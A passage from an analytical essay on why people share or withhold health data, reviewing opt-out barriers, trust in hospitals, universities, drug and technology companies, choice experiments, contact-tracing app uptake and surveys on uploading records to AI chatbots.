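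In each case, the hospital told her she could opt out or refuse. Learning how took 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas. Even then, the hospital would not follow its own policy of letting patients refuse the photographs and recordings.

Rosenblat studies consent forms for a living, and most patients with a worrying diagnosis would have given up much sooner. A low opt-out count at this hospital would therefore be almost useless for estimating how many patients wanted to opt out. This one case shows that people can stay in a scheme without having chosen it.

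In The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026), Rosenblat describes a Virginia clinic whose online check-in offered only an "I accept" button, although the privacy notice said that patients could decline. She emailed the address in the notice and an employee replied the same day. A day later, the company handling the clinic's records agreed to opt her out before the appointment. The article can't show how often check-in forms omit the option to decline. Rosenblat registered at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states, but they weren't a random sample, and journalists naturally write up the worst cases. Legacy Health (2025), another health system, offers a form for opting out of the same Epic network.

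That is a much easier way to refuse, but she still had to interrupt her check-in to write to a stranger. Many patients told Rosenblat they feared that objecting would get them labelled as inconvenient and make it harder to get care. Lior Strahilevitz, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, called the Virginia form a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make.

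Hospitals have a good reason to make sharing the default. Patients' records are often scattered among several providers, and a doctor who can see all of them may treat the patient better. Many patients would probably agree to share their records if a receptionist explained this, but that doesn't justify requiring those who object to get a form notarized. To learn how many people stay in because opting out is difficult, researchers would have to compare similar patients who face easy and difficult opt-outs.

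### The false choice

Rosenblat also spoke to Shira Fischer, a physician in Boston who was looking for a speech pathologist to treat her child's lisp. One clinic would not see the child unless Fischer let it record the appointment and use the video for training. She refused and eventually found another pathologist, but she would have had to accept the clinic's condition if there had been nowhere else to go.

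Harari (2020), in *The world after coronavirus*, draws a similar conclusion about epidemics. He predicts that people will usually choose health over privacy, then immediately calls making them choose "the very root of the problem", because they can have both. He argues that South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore relied far more on testing, honest reporting and willing cooperation than on tracking apps. Billions of people, he adds, wash their hands without "soap police" watching them because they understand what germs do.

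His prediction and his conclusion are compatible. He predicts what people will do when a government makes them choose between health and privacy, and he blames whoever forced that choice on them. So he can also welcome the monitoring of his own temperature and blood pressure, provided that he uses the data to make better decisions and no government uses it to become all-powerful. Singapore turned out to be an awkward example, however, because its police later used contact-tracing data. Willing cooperation doesn't protect people if the authorities can later change how they use the data.

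Jake Goldenfein, Ben Green and Salome Viljoen make a more political argument in *Privacy Versus Health Is a False Trade-Off* (Jacobin, 2020). They accept that fighting a pandemic requires good data about who has been infected and which measures worked, but they trace both the loss of privacy and the poor funding of public health to the same exploitation. When a society neglects its public health system and then asks technology firms for help, the help comes with surveillance. They therefore want to change how institutions collect and govern data, rather than ask individuals to decide how much privacy to give up.

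Others think that denying any conflict between privacy and health is a way to avoid a hard choice. Bambauer and Ray (2020) point out that during the pandemic, societies reconsidered the usual rules for working, travelling and worshipping to save lives. They found it "confounding" that so many commentators refused to reconsider data privacy too. Susser agrees that trade-offs can be real. He values privacy for what it makes possible, such as intimacy and free thought, so he thinks it is reasonable to weigh it against other goods. But he warns against treating it as an individual's interest that stands in the way of everyone's health. Societies without privacy become more conformist and more open to authoritarian rule, so privacy and health are both public goods. He would have independent or democratic bodies weigh them, because those who stand to benefit from the data shouldn't decide.

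Contact-tracing apps that match contacts on users' phones, without a central database, protect privacy but, as Kift notes, limit officials' ability to launch targeted public health measures. With central data, officials might see that a dozen infections began in one restaurant and send a testing team there. They couldn't see that pattern if the data stayed on people's phones. The extra privacy may be worth that loss.

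So the choice is false for some kinds of exposure and real for others. A hospital can treat a patient without owning her photographs for use for any lawful purpose, but a health department does lose something when it can't see where infections cluster. Assuming that all such choices are false, or that all are unavoidable, is lazy. Somebody has to work out, for each service, how much of the benefit would remain with less exposure.

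### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody in this dispute denies that many people share their health data. The disagreement is about why they do it and what follows, which comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- **Conditions.** If the recipient or the purpose changes while the benefit stays the same, how many people change their answer? If hardly anyone does, the conditional view is wrong.
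- **Refusal.** How many people refuse when refusing is easy and costs them no care? If most still share, neither obstacles nor resignation can be the main reason.
- **Backlash.** When people discover a use they didn't expect, do they withdraw their data, and do better terms bring them back?
- **Destination.** Does health data stay under the terms on which people gave it once it reaches an AI company?
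- **Other people.** How much can a custodian infer about those who refused? If it can infer a lot, individual choices neither reveal the full cost of sharing nor protect the people who say no.
- **Influence.** Does intimate data help anyone to change what people do, beyond what the best single message for everyone would achieve? Harari's alarm depends on the answer.
- **Separation.** How much of the health benefit is lost when a service exposes less?

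## What people say they would share, and whom they trust with it

The easiest of these questions to test is whether people change their answer when the recipient changes, because an experimenter can keep everything else the same, as discrete choice experiments do.

### Changing only the recipient

The arithmetic comes from random utility theory, which economists also use to study shopping and travel. It assumes that each situation has some overall appeal to the respondent, called its utility, U:

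U = V + ε

V is the sum introduced earlier, with one weight for each feature on the screen. The remainder, ε, covers whatever the researchers can't see, such as a bad experience with a hospital or a hurried click. The respondent accepts if U is above zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails, the chance that she accepts is 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), the formula given earlier. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most likely.

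Viberg Johansson and colleagues estimated their weights from 1,967 questionnaires that people in the four countries filled in during late 2020. Suppose a hospital has collected a patient's data and somebody else wants it to develop a new product. A committee reviews both the transfer and the later use, and the patient hears about the plan and may opt out. The published weights are 0.11 for the hospital, 0.15 for the purpose, 0.27 for the review and 0.51 for the notice with an opt-out. A constant of 0.51, which applies to every situation, brings the sum to 1.55. Adding the weight for each recipient gives:

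| Recipient | Weight | V | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | 0.17 | 1.72 | 85% |
| Academic research project | 0.12 | 1.67 | 84% |
| Drug company | −0.03 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Technology company | −0.26 | 1.29 | 78% |

Replacing the national authority with a technology company lowers predicted acceptance by about six percentage points. If patients are also no longer told about the transfer, predicted acceptance falls much further, to 47%, because the weight for information drops from 0.51 to −0.90. This weight varies the most between its best and worst levels, with a range of 1.41, followed by review (0.79), purpose (0.68) and recipient (0.43).

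These ranges depend on what the researchers put on the list. All four recipients were organisations with a plausible interest in health. If the list had included an employer or a life insurer, the recipient would probably have mattered more.

The constant is a bigger problem. Viberg Johansson and colleagues say it counts towards rejecting, and conclude that respondents on average preferred not to share. But this conflicts with their published acceptance rates, 85% for the best combination of features and 14% for the worst, which can be reproduced only if the constant counts towards accepting. If it counted towards rejecting, the table would run from 67% for the national authority to 57% for the technology company. The gap between recipients is fairly small either way, so the comparisons are safer to use than the absolute levels.

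In a larger follow-up, *Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing*, Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues (2023) added eight countries, for a total of 12 countries and 5,015 respondents. They report that 84% preferred not to share, but that figure also depends on interpreting a positive constant as reluctance.

The study sorted respondents into four groups by their patterns of answers, and all four disliked marketing more than any other purpose for using the data. Information and consent mattered most to three of the groups, which made up 61% of the sample, while the purpose mattered most to the fourth. In one group, about 24% of the sample, it made no real difference who would use the data. An average weight for "technology company" therefore combines the answers of people who care a great deal about who receives the data with those of people who hardly care.

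Across the 12 countries in the follow-up, people generally preferred to be asked for consent, whereas the four-country study had found a narrow preference for an opt-out (0.51 to 0.47).

### What older experiments add

A much larger experiment is also much older. Patil, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Public preferences for electronic health data storage, access, and sharing*, surveyed 20,882 people in 27 European Union countries between August and November 2013. Each respondent chose five times between two devices or systems for storing health data, and could also choose neither. With several options, the chance of choosing one of them is its share of a total:

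P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(neither))

Respondents liked systems that stored their lifelong conditions as well as basic information, but they were much less keen on letting people other than medical staff see the data. If a system that only medical staff can view scores 0, one also open to close relatives scores −0.05, to health insurers −0.43, to academic researchers −0.53 and to drug companies −0.82. Given two otherwise identical systems, people would choose the one limited to medical staff about 2.3 times as often as the one also open to drug companies, since e^0.82 is about 2.3.

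The academics' low score is surprising because the survey promised that they would not see names, but made no such promise about insurers or drug companies. Patil and colleagues warn that this difference makes the three groups harder to compare, though it should have raised the academics' score. A likelier explanation for the low score is that respondents were choosing a system for their own care, which would work no better for them if researchers had access to it. The fieldwork also coincided with Edward Snowden's revelations about American and British surveillance, which may have made people warier of everyone.

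Universities did much better in a German experiment in mid-2022 where people knew what the data was for. Researchers showed about 1,000 people short descriptions in which smartphone or smartwatch readings, medical records or blood samples went to a public health agency, a university research centre or a private company. The recipient would use the data either for cancer research or to advise the person on avoiding cancer. On a seven-point scale of willingness to share, the university scored 0.38 points higher than the public health agency and 0.66 points higher than the private company.

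People were 0.26 points less willing to share data for personal advice than for cancer research, although the researchers had expected them to share more readily for their own benefit. They were also 0.62 points more willing to share blood samples than sensor readings, when the researchers had expected them to be least willing to share blood. Average willingness was lowest, at 3.37, for sending sensor readings to a public health agency in return for personal advice. This is close to the exchange in Harari's thought experiment, except that these people could refuse.

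The result suggests that the offer of a health benefit doesn't always persuade people to share data about their bodies. But general advice about avoiding cancer is a weaker offer than an explanation of an alarming blood test. Every vignette also included a guarantee that the data would be safe and anonymous, which no real custodian can fully promise.

*Pricing through health apps generated data* (Heidel, Hagist and Schlereth, 2021) estimated the price of people's self-tracked health data in Germany. In December 2019, its 842 main respondents made ten choices among three offers for their data, then accepted or refused six more. From these answers, the study estimated that drug and medical device companies would have to pay an average of €237.30 a month for all types of data.

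That average is far too precise. The highest offer in the main survey was €75 a month, and the average is more than three times that. A parallel survey of 272 people used lower offers, and Heidel and colleagues found that the offers influenced what people expected, so people had no settled price in mind. The average also combines people who wanted fairly little with people who wanted a lot, so hardly anyone may have wanted an amount close to it.

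The design also left out one of people's main concerns, how their data would be stored. Heidel and colleagues included storage in a pilot with 35 respondents, but dropped it because respondents looked only at that. The final price therefore doesn't reflect concerns about storage.

All of these experiments took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They are still useful for comparing recipients and purposes, but they are poor evidence of how many people would now share their data with an AI company.

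### Asking about AI

Even recent reviews rest largely on that older evidence. *Patient and Public Willingness to Share Personal Health Data* (Baines, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covered 135 papers with 164,478 participants, but its search ended in August 2021. Nearly half the papers came from the United States, and the reviewers did not assess their quality. They found broad support for letting third parties use health data, on conditions such as a clear benefit and control over who sees what. Worries about privacy and security were the most common obstacle.

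Comparing percentages between surveys is risky. Benevento, Mandarelli and colleagues reviewed 89 papers for *Measuring the willingness to share personal health information* (2023) and found no validated tool for measuring that willingness. Two surveys about health AI show how widely the answers can differ.

For the first study, *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, Lee, Yoo and Kim (2025) asked 1,002 South Korean adults in January 2023 whether they would provide data to third parties for future AI in healthcare. Of these, 72.8% would share their medical records, 72.3% lifestyle data from phones or wearables, 71.3% biometric data and 64.1% genetic data. Unlike the Germans, the Koreans were about equally willing to share medical records and lifestyle data. The respondents came from an online panel, and three-quarters had used a health app, so they were probably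 more comfortable with technology than South Koreans as a whole.

The second survey, from the US, is much less encouraging for AI companies. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,031 people aged 50 or over in February 2026 and found that 69% were not comfortable giving their health information or medical documents to an AI tool made specifically for health.

The two surveys differ too much to show that Koreans are more than twice as willing to share as Americans. The Americans were older and answered three years later. They were also asked about giving documents to a chatbot, while the Koreans were asked about helping to develop future healthcare, with no particular company specified. The same person could consistently say no to the first question and yes to the second.

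When AARP asked why people were uneasy, the most common reason was that they preferred a doctor to explain their health to them (63%). The second was fear that the information would be shared or sold without consent (61%), and 58% didn't know how the AI system would use it. The 69% therefore reflects more than concern about privacy, and some of these people might still refuse if the tool were perfectly secure.

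Asking a question is much more common than uploading a file. Among the older Americans who use AI, 41% had asked a tool about health, 11% had shared a document such as a test result, and 4% had connected their medical records or a wellness app. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT that July, so the 4% figure may be out of date. A person who asks about a symptom may not think of it as sharing health data, but the company still receives the description.

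Conversations give a better idea of what people mean by their conditions. For *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) held eight online focus groups with 41 British adults in mid-2024. Participants were most comfortable with a university's request for limited data for a cancer project. They were more hesitant about a request, made during a mental health appointment, to add their data to a broad research database. They worried most about a request for a child's data that involved companies and transfers abroad. Several features changed from one request to the next, so the discussions can't show which one caused the unease.

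Participants wanted researchers to ask for particular data and explain why they needed it. One saw "no point to pouring it all in" to see what happens, though some thought that AI would work better with large and varied datasets. Training a general-purpose model on whatever users upload is close to what participants objected to, even if it improves the model's medical answers. They had these reservations even though they might be expected to favour sharing, since the organisers recruited them partly from a register of people willing to hear about research.

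### The custodians compared

People usually trust doctors and public health services most with their health data. *Stakeholders’ perceptions of personal health data sharing*, a 2024 review, cites an American study in which 78% trusted health professionals to keep their data private. It also cites a 2021 study from Singapore in which people most trusted public health institutions and hospitals. Most British adults think they can trust the National Health Service (NHS) with their data "usually" or "almost always", according to *Trust and Perceived Trustworthiness in Health-Related Data Sharing Among UK Adults* (2025). The reason they chose most often was that the NHS behaves responsibly.

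That lead may not hold everywhere. *Association Between Trust in Health Care Professionals and Health Care Access* used a 2023 survey of 21 countries that asked about trust in general, not about data. In India, 67.8% called health professionals somewhat or very trustworthy. In Indonesia, only 2.1% called them untrustworthy, but 60.1% said they were neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, so fewer than 40% expressed trust. Peru had the largest share who thought them untrustworthy, at 18.6%. Where many people doubt their doctors, doctors have less of an advantage over chatbots.

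People often trust universities as much as they trust the health system. *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research* (2026), a survey of 366 people in Quebec, found that 83% had high or very high trust in university researchers, the same share as for researchers from the healthcare system. The 2013 European experiment is the main exception.

Trust in governments is harder to summarise, partly because "government" covers both public health authorities and the police. Participants in the four-country experiment slightly preferred the national authority to academic research, and 77% of the Quebec respondents trusted researchers from government-related organisations. But Germans preferred universities to their public health agencies, and Baines and colleagues report that people are less willing to share with recipients such as governments. In the 2013 survey,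 48.9% of respondents were concerned about people such as the police gaining access to their personal information.

People tend to be wary of drug companies when asked about them in general, but much more comfortable when the question mentions medicines. Baines and colleagues describe a study of about 215 people in which 92.6% were comfortable with drug companies using their data to develop new treatments. One participant in Kuo and colleagues' focus groups said of companies that "illness is money for them", yet many accepted that companies could make a profit if patients benefited. Contextual integrity would predict this, since developing a treatment serves the purposes of medicine, which advertising one mostly doesn't.

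People are especially wary of insurers, because insurers can use what they learn about a person against them. In the same study, 79.5% were comfortable with insurers checking that patients had received the recommended care, but only 50.9% were comfortable with insurers using the same data to decide on eligibility or payment, where the person might lose money or cover.

People usually trust technology firms least with their health data. Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, which surveyed 1,279 people in May 2026, found that 35% supported the NHS working with technology companies, compared with 42% for drug companies and 47% for research organisations. In Singapore, Facebook was the least trusted institution. The Quebec survey didn't cover technology firms separately, but 59% trusted researchers from private companies in Quebec and 42% trusted those from private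 companies elsewhere. Most of the world's patients would have to send their records abroad to use a leading chatbot, so the 42% figure may be the better guide to how many would trust the company that runs it.

The order is not the same everywhere, even within Europe. Patil and colleagues published separate adjustments for countries that departed from the general pattern. Adding these to the general scores gives the following, where a number closer to zero means less dislike:

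| | Insurers | Academic researchers | Drug companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pattern | −0.43 | −0.53 | −0.82 |
| Greece | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.82 |
| Latvia | −0.07 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Estonia | −0.43 | −0.17 | −1.07 |

Each row has a different order. Greeks disliked insurers most and Latvians disliked them least. Small gaps may be noise, including the one between insurers and researchers in the general pattern, but the difference between Greece and Latvia is too large to dismiss so easily. Patil and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain Estonians' mild view of researchers, because the country had built a well-known national genetic database.

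Trust rankings also differ within countries. Biasiotto and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Italian and Spanish respondents preferred to have technology companies collect their data, drug companies use it, and nobody review the transfer. The researchers couldn't explain why. These people may distrust public institutions, but some may have answered carelessly.

Studies also disagree about how much the recipient matters compared with the purpose. Van Schyndel, van Noord and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance*, surveyed 1,041 adults in Flanders in January 2024. Whether the recipient was public or private made far more difference than the purpose, the opposite of the result in the four-country choice experiment. But the survey's twelve scenarios also varied the data. In one, a family doctor received lifestyle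 data to tailor care, while in another a drug company received records of medicine purchases for marketing. The choice experiment separated these features more cleanly, so its weights are better evidence, at least for the four recipients it included.

### People who say they opted out

In the UK tracker, people who said they had opted out of sharing their patient data were more trusting than average. Among them, 64% were confident that the NHS has strong protections for their data, compared with 52% of all respondents. The overall figure includes them, so confidence among everyone else must have been about 48%. They were also more likely to support using patient data to develop digital tools (42% to 35%) and to use the NHS app (83% to 74%).

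Many of the respondents who said they had opted out probably had not. Understanding Patient Data warns that 27% thought they had, while the official national rate at the end of May was 5.62%. Even if everyone with a registered opt-out reported it, they would make up only about a fifth of those who claimed one. Some of the others may have been thinking of another choice, such as a form they filled in at their doctor's surgery. Women reported fewer opt-outs than men, which also contradicts the official statistics.

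Understanding Patient Data concludes that opt-outs seem to reflect "informed caution" and a desire for control. The caution is plausible, but it is hard to call people informed if most of them are wrong about their own opt-out status. At least three other explanations fit the figures.

One possible explanation is that patients are confident in the NHS's data protection because they believe in the opt-out. A patient who thinks that researchers and companies can't see her record has less reason to worry about how well the NHS protects it. If she learned that they were using her data after all, she might lose that confidence.

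Another possible explanation is that some people pay more attention to their health data. They use the app, know about the schemes and approve of many of them, but they also look for the settings, so they might opt out of one use while supporting others.

In the tracker, Londoners and people from ethnic minorities reported both greater awareness of how data is used and more opt-outs, and the minority respondents also expressed more support in several areas. Real engagement would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. The minority respondents' higher support needs explaining because Baines and colleagues found that Black participants were often less willing than white participants to share their data.

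Staying in isn't a reliable sign of trust either. Rosenblat found that opting out can be hard, and 36% of the tracker's respondents didn't know they could opt out, while another 21% were unsure.

Comfort is an equally poor guide. In the tracker, 89% were comfortable with the use of their own data, but that appears to include the 49% who said it depended on the situation, which would leave about 40% comfortable without conditions. Of those who felt comfortable, 41% said they had opted out. That group can't be the whole 89%, because more than 36% of the sample would then have reported opting out, and only 27% did. If it is the 40%, most of the people who claimed to have opted out were comfortable with the use of their data.

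Trusting a custodian can mean believing that it will keep data secure, use the data well, or respect a refusal. Someone may trust the NHS in all three ways and still not want a technology company to have her record, as the dispute over Palantir suggests. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking respondents for permission to check their answers against the official register, then asking those who were mistaken whether they want to opt out now.

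## What people do when the choice is real

People may share more than they say they would in surveys, as the privacy paradox leads us to expect, or they may share less. To find out, researchers have to follow a survey with a real request to the same respondents, and they seldom do. In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, Wang and Dubey (2024) asked 494 Americans to imagine donating their medical records to help develop a new treatment, but did not then request the records. When the recipient was a non-profit organisation, 89% said they were willing, even if the description mentioned no privacy protection.

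### The same people, asked twice

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compares how willing people said they were to donate their data with what they did when asked. The researchers, based in Hungary, studied social media data rather than health data. In May 2022, 1,000 members of an online panel each read about 12 imaginary research projects and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to donate their data. The projects differed in which platforms they covered, what data they left out, how long the donation took and how much they paid participants. Nine months later, the researchers invited the same people to a real project.

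Of the 769 people who could take part, 62% consented but only 21% donated. The correlation between rating and donating was 0.28, which means the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in donating. Among people who had given the top rating, 34.7% donated, compared with 7.7% of those who had given a zero. Anyone who used the ratings as a forecast would still have expected far too many donations.

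Privacy explains only part of the shortfall. Donors had to download their files from Facebook and Google, upload them to the project's website and fill in a 30-minute questionnaire. About 41% of the sample consented and then gave up, either before the upload or partway through. Some may have had second thoughts about privacy, but many probably found the process too much work. Connecting a medical record to ChatGPT takes far less effort, so a survey asking whether people would do it might overestimate actual sharing by less, or even underestimate it.

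Different traits predicted stated willingness to donate and actual donation. Fewer than 20% of the people least open to new experiences said they were willing, compared with more than 65% of the most open, but openness made no difference to who donated. Education had no clear effect on stated willingness, but the predicted chance of donating rose from under 10% for people with the least schooling to over 30% for graduates, perhaps because graduates found the technical steps easier.

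Worry about how much data companies collect was one of the few things that predicted both whether people said they were willing to donate and whether they did. Each extra point on the worry scale lowered the chance that people said they were willing by about 13 percentage points and the chance that they donated by about 7, so their concern carried over into behaviour at roughly half the strength.

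Defenders of choice experiments can reply that the experiments were meant only to compare conditions, not to forecast how many people would share. Kmetty and Stefkovics did not test whether changing the recipient or purpose affects real donations as it affects survey answers, but they recommend doing so. Encouragingly, ratings of the best-paid imaginary projects, which most resembled the real one, predicted donations better than ratings of all 12. The delay between the survey and the real request may also have weakened the link between answers and donations. In an earlier study that Kmetty and Stefkovics describe, Keusch and colleagues asked for Facebook data at the end of the survey. About 80% agreed and only about a third managed to donate, but much the same traits predicted agreeing and donating.

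### The Dutch contact-tracing app

Research on contact-tracing apps comes closer to medicine. *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, 2020) describes a discrete choice experiment run in April 2020, before the Netherlands had such an app. The 900 participants matched the Dutch population in age, sex and education, and each chose 14 times between two possible apps and no app. The apps differed in features such as who would receive a warning, whether every contact would get a test, and whether users would earn up to €10 a month. Privacy did not vary, because the researchers told everyone that the app would meet European privacy and security rules.

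About 51% of respondents chose an app every time, 25% never did, and 24% chose according to the features. To predict uptake, the researchers estimated weights for each person, used the formula given earlier to convert them into a chance of accepting, and averaged the results. They set the chance at zero for people who had never chosen an app. Predicted uptake for the most realistic version was 64.1%, just above the government's target of 60%. Features made little difference to predicted uptake, which ranged from 59.3% for the least attractive app to 65.7% for the most attractive.

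Actual uptake was much lower. *The epidemiological impact of digital and manual contact tracing* cites estimates that by the end of May 2021, almost 30% of the population had downloaded the app, CoronaMelder, and about 18% were still using it. The Dutch Ministry of Health put the number of active users at nearly 3 million, or about 17%. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* reports that of 29,766 residents of the Amsterdam region who tested positive between October 2020 and February 2021, 16% used the app.

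The experiment's own data gave reason to doubt its prediction of 64.1% uptake. When Jonker and colleagues asked directly, only 43.1% of respondents agreed that they would use a contact-tracing app if one became available. Even among those who had chosen an app in every task, a third did not agree. Yet the prediction implies that people who had chosen an app at least once would install one with an average probability of about 86%. People evidently pick the better of two apps on a screen much more readily than they install one. In this case, the direct question predicted actual use more accurately than the choice experiment did, though 43.1% was still more than twice the share who became active users.

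The Dutch were not unusual. *Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices* cites a survey of 1,849 adults in five countries, including the United Kingdom, in which 74.8% said they would install or keep such an app. But only about 28% of the British population downloaded their country's app, as did 28% of Norwegians and 17% of Canadians.

People can be reluctant to use a health app for reasons other than privacy, so their reluctance alone does not show that most people put privacy before health. In *The Dutch COVID-19 Contact Tracing App (the CoronaMelder)*, a usability study, participants doubted both the app's usefulness and its privacy, and some did not understand how it protected them. Their doubts about its usefulness were reasonable, since only around 2% of all Dutch coronavirus tests followed a warning from the app, and those tests were less likely than others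 to be positive. Jonker and colleagues had also cautioned that people might cooperate less once the epidemic seemed less serious than it did in April.

Choice experiments can predict behavior more accurately than this. The same researchers mention studies of flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening that correctly predicted over 90% of individual choices. Those services are already familiar to people and raise fewer privacy questions.

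In both the Hungarian and the Dutch case, people shared less than their answers suggested, which is the reverse of the privacy paradox. They held back because sharing took effort and they doubted the benefit, so a company that removes both obstacles can expect people to share more.

### Putting a price on exposure

Experimenters can make a choice real by paying for data. At HP Labs, Bernardo Huberman, Eytan Adar and Leslie Fine ran a reverse second-price auction in which people sold private facts about themselves, including their weight. In this kind of auction, each participant names the lowest payment she would accept, and the lowest bidder sells her information for the second-lowest amount bid. If three people ask for $5, $20 and $60, the first reveals her weight and receives $20. Because someone else's bid sets her payment, asking for more than her true minimum can only lose her the sale,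 and asking for less may force her to sell for less than that minimum.

People who thought they were overweight asked for more money to step on a scale in front of the group than people of average weight did, according to Slashdot's *Weighing the Value of Privacy*. The price people asked depended on how far they were, or believed they were, from the group's average. A later experiment, *Is Your Privacy for Sale?*, also found an association between weight and asking price, though the estimate was imprecise.

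We learn little from an average price for health data, because whether a measurement is worth hiding varies from person to person. A company that offers everyone the same payment will therefore tend to attract people with unremarkable results. Someone's price can also fall, even if they have just as much to hide, when the information can already be inferred from other people's data.

The auction assumes that people consider what they are selling. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, tested what happens when they can avoid doing so. He recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a survey about their health and finances. They could answer anonymously or log in with Facebook, which attached their name, profile picture and email address to their answers. In one randomly selected group, people were offered an extra 50 cents to log in, and 67% refused. Most people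 shown a list of rising offers still refused at $2.50.

Another group chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus without initially seeing which option required the Facebook login. They could find out instantly and for free by clicking a button. Most (56%) did not click, and only 40% kept their profile private.

The economists' rule gives incompatible answers here. It implies that 67% of people value their profile at more than 50 cents if they see the trade, but only 40% do if they have to click to see it. People seem to have preferred not to know, rather than being too lazy to click, because Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, reports that they did not behave this way when the hidden information was about money. Svirsky cites a similar case in medicine, a study in which 27% of injecting drug users who had taken an HIV test never came back for the result.

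Svirsky's experiment complicates Cofone's proposal to reduce people's uncertainty by making privacy risks easier to assess. The disclosure in the experiment was only two words long ("high privacy" or "low privacy"), and most people still didn't read it. Both researchers can be right, because Cofone is concerned with what may happen to the data later, which no such disclosure could have told participants. But a clear privacy notice will not help frightened patients who would rather not read it.

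Publicity about a privacy scandal made people look at the hidden consequences of their choice, but only for a while. Svirsky happened to run the experiment before, during and after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. At the height of the scandal, 58% of the group whose privacy consequences were hidden kept their profile private. Forty days later, the share was back to 46%. Among people who saw the consequences from the start, the share barely changed, at 64% compared with 67% before the scandal.

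If people's choices shift this easily, they may have no settled preferences about privacy. Lee and Weber (2023) examined that possibility in *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, using information much closer to a medical record. Their 216 participants each received two reports about themselves, one on their intelligence and one on their body composition. They made 20 decisions about how many other people would see each report, knowing that the experimenters might carry out any one of them.

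The test of consistency comes from economics, where it has the name "generalised axiom of revealed preference". Write a choice as a pair: the number of people who see the body report, then the number who see the intelligence report. Suppose a woman who wants as few viewers as possible picks (2, 6) when (4, 4) is also available. She has shown that she likes (2, 6) at least as much as (4, 4). In a later decision she picks (4, 4), although (2, 5) is available. She must then like (4, 4) at least as much as (2, 5), which is better for her than (2, 6) because one person fewer sees her intelligence report. Together, the choices imply

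(2, 6) ≥ (4, 4) ≥ (2, 5) > (2, 6)

so (2, 6) would have to be better than itself. No stable preference can produce that pattern. The axiom rules out such circles, however many choices they run through.

By this test, 63% of participants were consistent, about the same as in studies of other topics. When Lee and Weber gave 94 people comparable decisions about losing money, about 44% were perfectly consistent, so people are no less consistent about privacy than about money.

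People struggle to convert their privacy preferences into prices. Only a third of the participants were consistent both when they chose who would see their reports and when they put a price on that exposure. People can know that they would rather hide their body fat than their test score without knowing what that is worth in francs. This is a good reason to distrust prices such as the €237 a month that German respondents seemed to want for their app data.

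Lee and Weber also checked what participants did outside the laboratory, sometimes by having them log in to their accounts. Those who had been happy to show their reports to others posted more on social networks. But they were not clearly more likely to use store loyalty cards or share their location with apps, where people give up data to get something in return. Only about 20 participants were in this group, so the comparison is weak, but the result fits Solove's warning against using one kind of disclosure to predict another.

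### Genetic tests under different laws

A test that may reveal a high risk of cancer has more serious consequences than a laboratory report on body fat. In *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, Miller and Tucker (2015) studied decisions about such tests, using the fact that American states have passed different genetic privacy laws at different times. They combined the laws with 81,543 responses to a national health survey in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Only 0.54% of respondents reported having taken a genetic test for cancer risk.

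The researchers compared changes in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere over the same years. Their main estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Type of law | Change in the share tested |
|---|---|
| Requires informed consent for genetic tests or data | −0.45 |
| Lets patients control whether others pass on their genetic data | +0.37 |
| Limits disclosure of health information in general | +0.30 |
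| Bans genetic discrimination | +0.08 (no clear effect) |

People seem to have been more willing to take a test when they could control where the result went next. This evidence from real health decisions supports the view that willingness is conditional. The laws on genetic data had no clear effect on flu shots or HIV tests, which makes it less likely that residents of these states had simply become more interested in preventive medicine.

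The fall in testing under consent laws is harder to interpret. A form that lists the risks may put patients off. But consent laws also seem to have made hospitals less likely to offer the tests, perhaps because of the extra work, so some patients never had a choice. Giving patients control over onward sharing did not lead hospitals to offer more tests, so the increase in testing there more likely came from patients feeling reassured.

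Laws against discrimination by insurers didn't reassure people, even though surveys suggest that people worry a great deal about insurers. Miller and Tucker suggest that the laws may have been too narrow or too little known, or that patients may already have been hiding results by paying for tests themselves. Insurers may also have covered fewer tests once they could no longer use the results, which would cancel out any gain in demand.

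The size of these estimates makes them somewhat suspect. A fall of 0.45 points is enormous when only 0.54% of people have taken the test, and the analysis includes only about 440 people who had. The effect of laws giving people control over onward sharing is also fragile. It was almost exactly zero when the researchers looked at those laws alone, and appeared only once they accounted for consent laws as well. The researchers attribute this to states often having both kinds of law, with effects that offset each other. That may be true, but the direction of these results is more believable than their size.

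### Health chatbots in 2026

Patients who upload a test result to a chatbot also make a real choice about health data, and they usually get something in return immediately. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, and 41% of those users had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. These uploaders made up 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. Among all adults, 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools.

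It is tempting to set the 77% against the 13% and call the result a privacy paradox. But 87% of adults had uploaded nothing, so most of the worried majority behaved just as their worry would suggest. A paradox requires the same people to be concerned and to upload. Among uploaders, 65% were concerned, and from this we can work out roughly how all adults divide up:

| Share of all adults | Uploaded | Did not upload | Total |
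|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 8.5% | 68.5% | 77% |
| Not concerned, or no answer | 4.5% | 18.5% | 23% |
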